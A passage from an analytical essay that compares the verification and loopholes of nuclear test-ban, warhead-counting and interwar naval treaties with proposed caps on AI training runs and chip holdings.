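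The limit took effect in April 1976. Before then, the United States tested new warheads and bombs at two to seven times the threshold. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests gave enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. All three exceed the 150-kiloton threshold, but the treaty did not stop the United States from deploying them. If lawmakers announced a per-run cap two years ahead, companies could likewise finish their largest runs before it took effect and keep the models.

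Warhead development continued under the limit. Over the next 14 years the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. Designers got better at predicting the yield of a large weapon from smaller tests, much as AI researchers use small runs to predict the results of large ones. Missiles also became more accurate, which reduced the need for very large warheads. The threshold still ruled out the higher-yield tests of new weapons that both countries had often conducted in the 1960s, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

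A temporary halt achieved even less. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985, yet it conducted 61 explosions from 1984 through 1987, almost as many as the 62 by the United States. Outside the halt, the Soviet Union averaged about two a month.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

Neither country could observe the yield of the other's tests directly. American seismologists measured the seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union and converted their magnitude to a yield with the formula

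magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

They estimated A and B from explosions of known yield, mainly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than one of equal yield in Nevada. The government already had evidence of this problem from 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

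When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 its scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates should be lowered, but they recommended only about half the reduction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Many seismologists disputed the accusations that Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* describes a study by Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, who found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, while the accusers had put them at 260 to 800. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues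 instead that the Carter administration introduced the correction for geology to avoid challenging Moscow.

The seismologists had the better evidence. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed the limit as Soviet tests had. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many explosions, and four of them could be checked against estimates from a different kind of seismic wave recorded in Norway. All four agreed to within about 30 percent. The sample is small and the check relies on Soviet figures, but the result fits the geological explanation.

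The dispute also shows why random error and bias need different treatment. American officials described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons undetected. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had only a 1-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less.

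Random errors also shrink when analysts average many measurements. If one measurement has an uncertainty factor of K, the average of n independent ones has a factor of

K^(1/√n)

With K = 2 and 20 tests, the factor is 1.17, so if the Soviet Union had conducted 20 tests at 200 kilotons, the average of the estimated yields would almost certainly have been between 171 and 234 kilotons, clearly above the limit. Averaging does not reduce bias, because the same rock distorts every measurement. An auditor who checks thousands of AI jobs can likewise expect random mistakes to cancel out, but a rule that omits a whole category of computation will distort every report.

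President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable gives the yield. The government predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test, which was over the limit. Soviet seismologists, measuring from abroad, got 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield.

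CORRTEX works only if the testing country announces the explosion and lets foreigners install the cable, so it cannot detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine argue that some American officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on the method delayed talks on a complete test ban. The two governments agreed on new inspection rules in June 1990, including the use of CORRTEX for tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, and the treaty finally entered into force that December.

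They had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers could not predict yields exactly. A cap on training runs would need less such leeway, because a developer can count FLOP as a run proceeds and stop at the limit, which is impossible with an explosion.

### Explosions in groups

Both countries had also used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as excavation. Nobody had found a way to tell a peaceful device from a weapon, so an exemption for peaceful projects would have let either country continue large weapons tests by calling them peaceful. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a US government document from 1976, says the weapons treaty "would have been incomplete" without a second treaty on peaceful explosions.

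The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) therefore applied the 150-kiloton limit to every explosion outside the weapons test sites. It treated explosions as a group if each followed the last within five seconds and if lines of no more than 40 kilometres each could connect all the sites. A group could total up to 1.5 megatons, enough for ten explosions of the largest permitted size. If the total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other country had to be able to measure each explosion separately.

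*Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, sent before the signing, explains the definition. Distant instruments could not reliably separate explosions that close together in time and place, so one explosion in a group might exceed the limit unnoticed. For groups above 150 kilotons, foreign observers could measure each explosion at the site. Above 500 kilotons, they could also install a local network of seismometers to look for an undeclared bomb. This was the first time the Soviet Union had accepted on-site observation on its territory.

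The rule is precise, but splitting a training run is a different problem. Ten 150-kiloton explosions do not test a 1.5-megaton warhead, whereas training runs months apart on different continents can produce one large model. A definition based on time and distance would miss those runs. AI regulators could still borrow the idea of inspecting a group of activities more closely as their combined size grows, even when each one is lawful.

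The group rule is also untested, because the United States conducted its last peaceful explosion in 1973 and the Soviet programme stopped in 1988, two years before the treaty entered into force.

### Counting warheads

Other treaties limited how many long-range nuclear weapons each country could have ready for use. The table compares the main three.

| Treaty | Limit for each country | How a bomber counted | Official means of checking |
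|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers, frozen at about existing numbers | Not at all | Satellites and other remote sensing |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | As one warhead, or usually 8 or 10 if equipped with long-range cruise missiles | Remote sensing, declarations and inspections |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | As one warhead | Remote sensing, declarations and inspections |

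Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the Soviet Union rejected inspections under SALT I for fear of espionage. That left satellite images, which could show missile silos but not the number of warheads on each missile. The agreement therefore limited launchers, and both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile. The Soviet SS-18 could carry ten, so its 308 silos could hold over 3,000 warheads. A limit on the number of chips would similarly allow countries to increase the computing power of each chip, unless it counted chips in H100-equivalents.

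START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. The host country opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, all at declared sites.

Bombers needed a special rule because their weapons are kept in storage in peacetime, so a count of loaded weapons would have been zero. Counting each bomber as one warhead was simple but greatly understated how many it could carry. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so a fleet of 60 would count as 60 warheads but could carry 1,200. A country could therefore comply with the limit of 1,550 warheads and still have many more available for use.

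A limit on a total can also be nearly meaningless because of the date chosen for it. The 2002 SORT treaty between the United States and Russia set a limit that officially applied for a single day, and the treaty had no inspections of its own. Baker quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who called it "domestic political theater".

Compliance with the inspected treaties has been good. Baker finds that neither the United States nor Russia is widely thought to have kept far more strategic weapons than it was allowed. Across START I, New START and a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the only accusation of a serious secret violation concerned a Russian missile of a banned type. This is weaker evidence that inspections work than it seems, because inspections don't face a hard test if nobody tries to defeat them. Still, the two governments may have complied partly because they expected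 any cheating to be caught.

Inspectors did worse when countries built secret facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations. For decades, its ordinary agreements let inspectors check little beyond declared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that these inspections missed, and part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to declared ones. After Iraq's programme was discovered in 1991, the agency negotiated wider powers, including access to almost any location. A register of AI chips could fail in the same way if inspectors visited only registered data centres.

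### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). The paper also mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months.

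Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same, but according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman made that complaint in late September. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state media article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), but that commitment does not limit any weapons.

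The United States and Russia can both rebuild their deployed forces fairly quickly, because New START did not limit warheads in storage. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports a Russian envoy's claim that the United States has confirmed it is ready to use this "return potential" and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, though the envoy is not a neutral source. A cap on research compute could be reversed even faster, because chips that serve customers can return to research within days. If a holdings limit kept the chips from being made at all, a country that left the agreement would have to wait for factories to produce them.

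### Battleships and cruisers

The naval treaties between the world wars offer a closer comparison of the two designs because they applied different limits to different ships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first in Washington in 1922.

| Type of ship | Largest ship allowed, 1922 | Total tonnage, 1922 | What changed in 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons | United States 525,000, Japan 315,000 | No new ones until 1937 |
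| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with some exceptions | United States 135,000, Japan 81,000 | Small carriers now counted too |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns | No limit | United States 323,500, Japan 208,850 |

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, a warship above 10,000 tons, or with guns larger than 8 inches, generally counted as a battleship and used up part of its country's total allowance. A country could build any number of ships just below that line. According to the summary of *Warships After Washington* (Pen & Sword Books), the treaty effectively stopped the building of new battleships for a decade but put more emphasis on large cruisers.

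Navies built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit, and designers tried to fit in as much speed and firepower as possible. The first two French ships had almost no armour, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. A per-run cap gives AI developers a similar reason to get more out of each FLOP. But shipbuilders soon had to give up armour to gain speed or guns, whereas AI training keeps getting more efficient.

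By 1930, Britain and its dominions had built or begun 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Japan had built or begun 12. That year they signed a treaty in London with the United States that capped such ships at 15 for Britain, 12 for Japan and 18 for the United States. The caps stopped the race in this type of ship, but Britain and Japan kept everything they had built during it. A holdings limit set after several years of chip buying may likewise do little more than preserve what companies already have.

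The London treaty also set total tonnages for smaller cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Within those totals, navies began building cruisers of almost 10,000 tons with 6-inch guns. Japan gave its Mogami class fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with ten 8-inch guns, turning the ships into the type the treaty had capped.

Japan also took advantage of treaty exemptions for small ships. The Washington treaty did not count aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed one, the Ryujo, to stay under that limit. The London treaty ended this exemption before the ship was finished, but it exempted most warships of up to 600 tons. Japan then built torpedo boats below that size and fitted them with so many weapons that one capsized in 1934.

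Negotiators put a lot of work into definitions. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, explains that the Washington treaty limited the guns on aircraft carriers so that nobody could add a flight deck to a battleship and call it a carrier. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* even defines a ship's weight, which is measured with the ship equipped for war but without fuel or water on board.

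The naval limits lasted only as long as governments were willing to keep them. France and Italy never accepted the limits on total cruiser tonnage, Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the main limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Tests, warheads and chips

Nuclear tests and AI experiments both produce knowledge that can improve many later designs. That makes the Threshold Test Ban Treaty the best precedent for how research continues under a per-run cap. However, a training run also produces the model, while a nuclear test does not produce a weapon for use. The United States could still deploy warheads above the treaty's 150-kiloton test limit, but a company that obeyed a per-run cap could not create a model that needed a larger run.

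Nuclear tests are also much easier to detect. Baker notes that a worldwide monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. An experiment on a few hundred chips produces no comparable signal outside the building.

The comparison between warheads and chips is weaker. A warhead is a finished weapon that cannot help make another, while a chip can train one model after another and run the agents that look for better methods. A limit on chips therefore restricts research, which limits on warheads never did. It also has a far higher economic cost, because chips, unlike warheads, have many civilian uses.

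Uranium and plutonium are closer to chips, since they have civilian uses and obtaining them in weapon-grade form is the hardest step in making a bomb. The IAEA keeps accounts of these materials and inspects often enough to notice a diversion before the country could finish a weapon, typically every 1, 3 or 12 months, but it does not generally cap how much a country has for peaceful purposes. Inspections that far apart would be far too slow for a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, which a large cluster could break within hours.

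None of the objects these treaties counted is much like software. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a missile and then subtract it from the total, but they can't do this with a model or a training method because there may be another copy.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about treaties on large-scale AI training. Supporters would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and set up a limited inspection system that could grow later, as nuclear inspections did. The first nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites. Inspectors later gained access to intermediate-range missiles, then to long-range ones. Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost at most about as much as the nuclear inspections that countries already accept. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

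*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) disputes the parallel, arguing that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has an equivalent way to detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm. This objection has little force against a holdings limit, because inspectors can count chips. It is stronger against rules that depend on what a model can do or what a computing job is for. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control offers no precedent for checking how someone uses software or computer hardware, and a per-run cap requires such checks.

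Baker also doubts that governments would accept equally costly inspections for AI while they consider its risks less urgent. Serious negotiations on nuclear weapons began after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the IAEA gained its wider powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.
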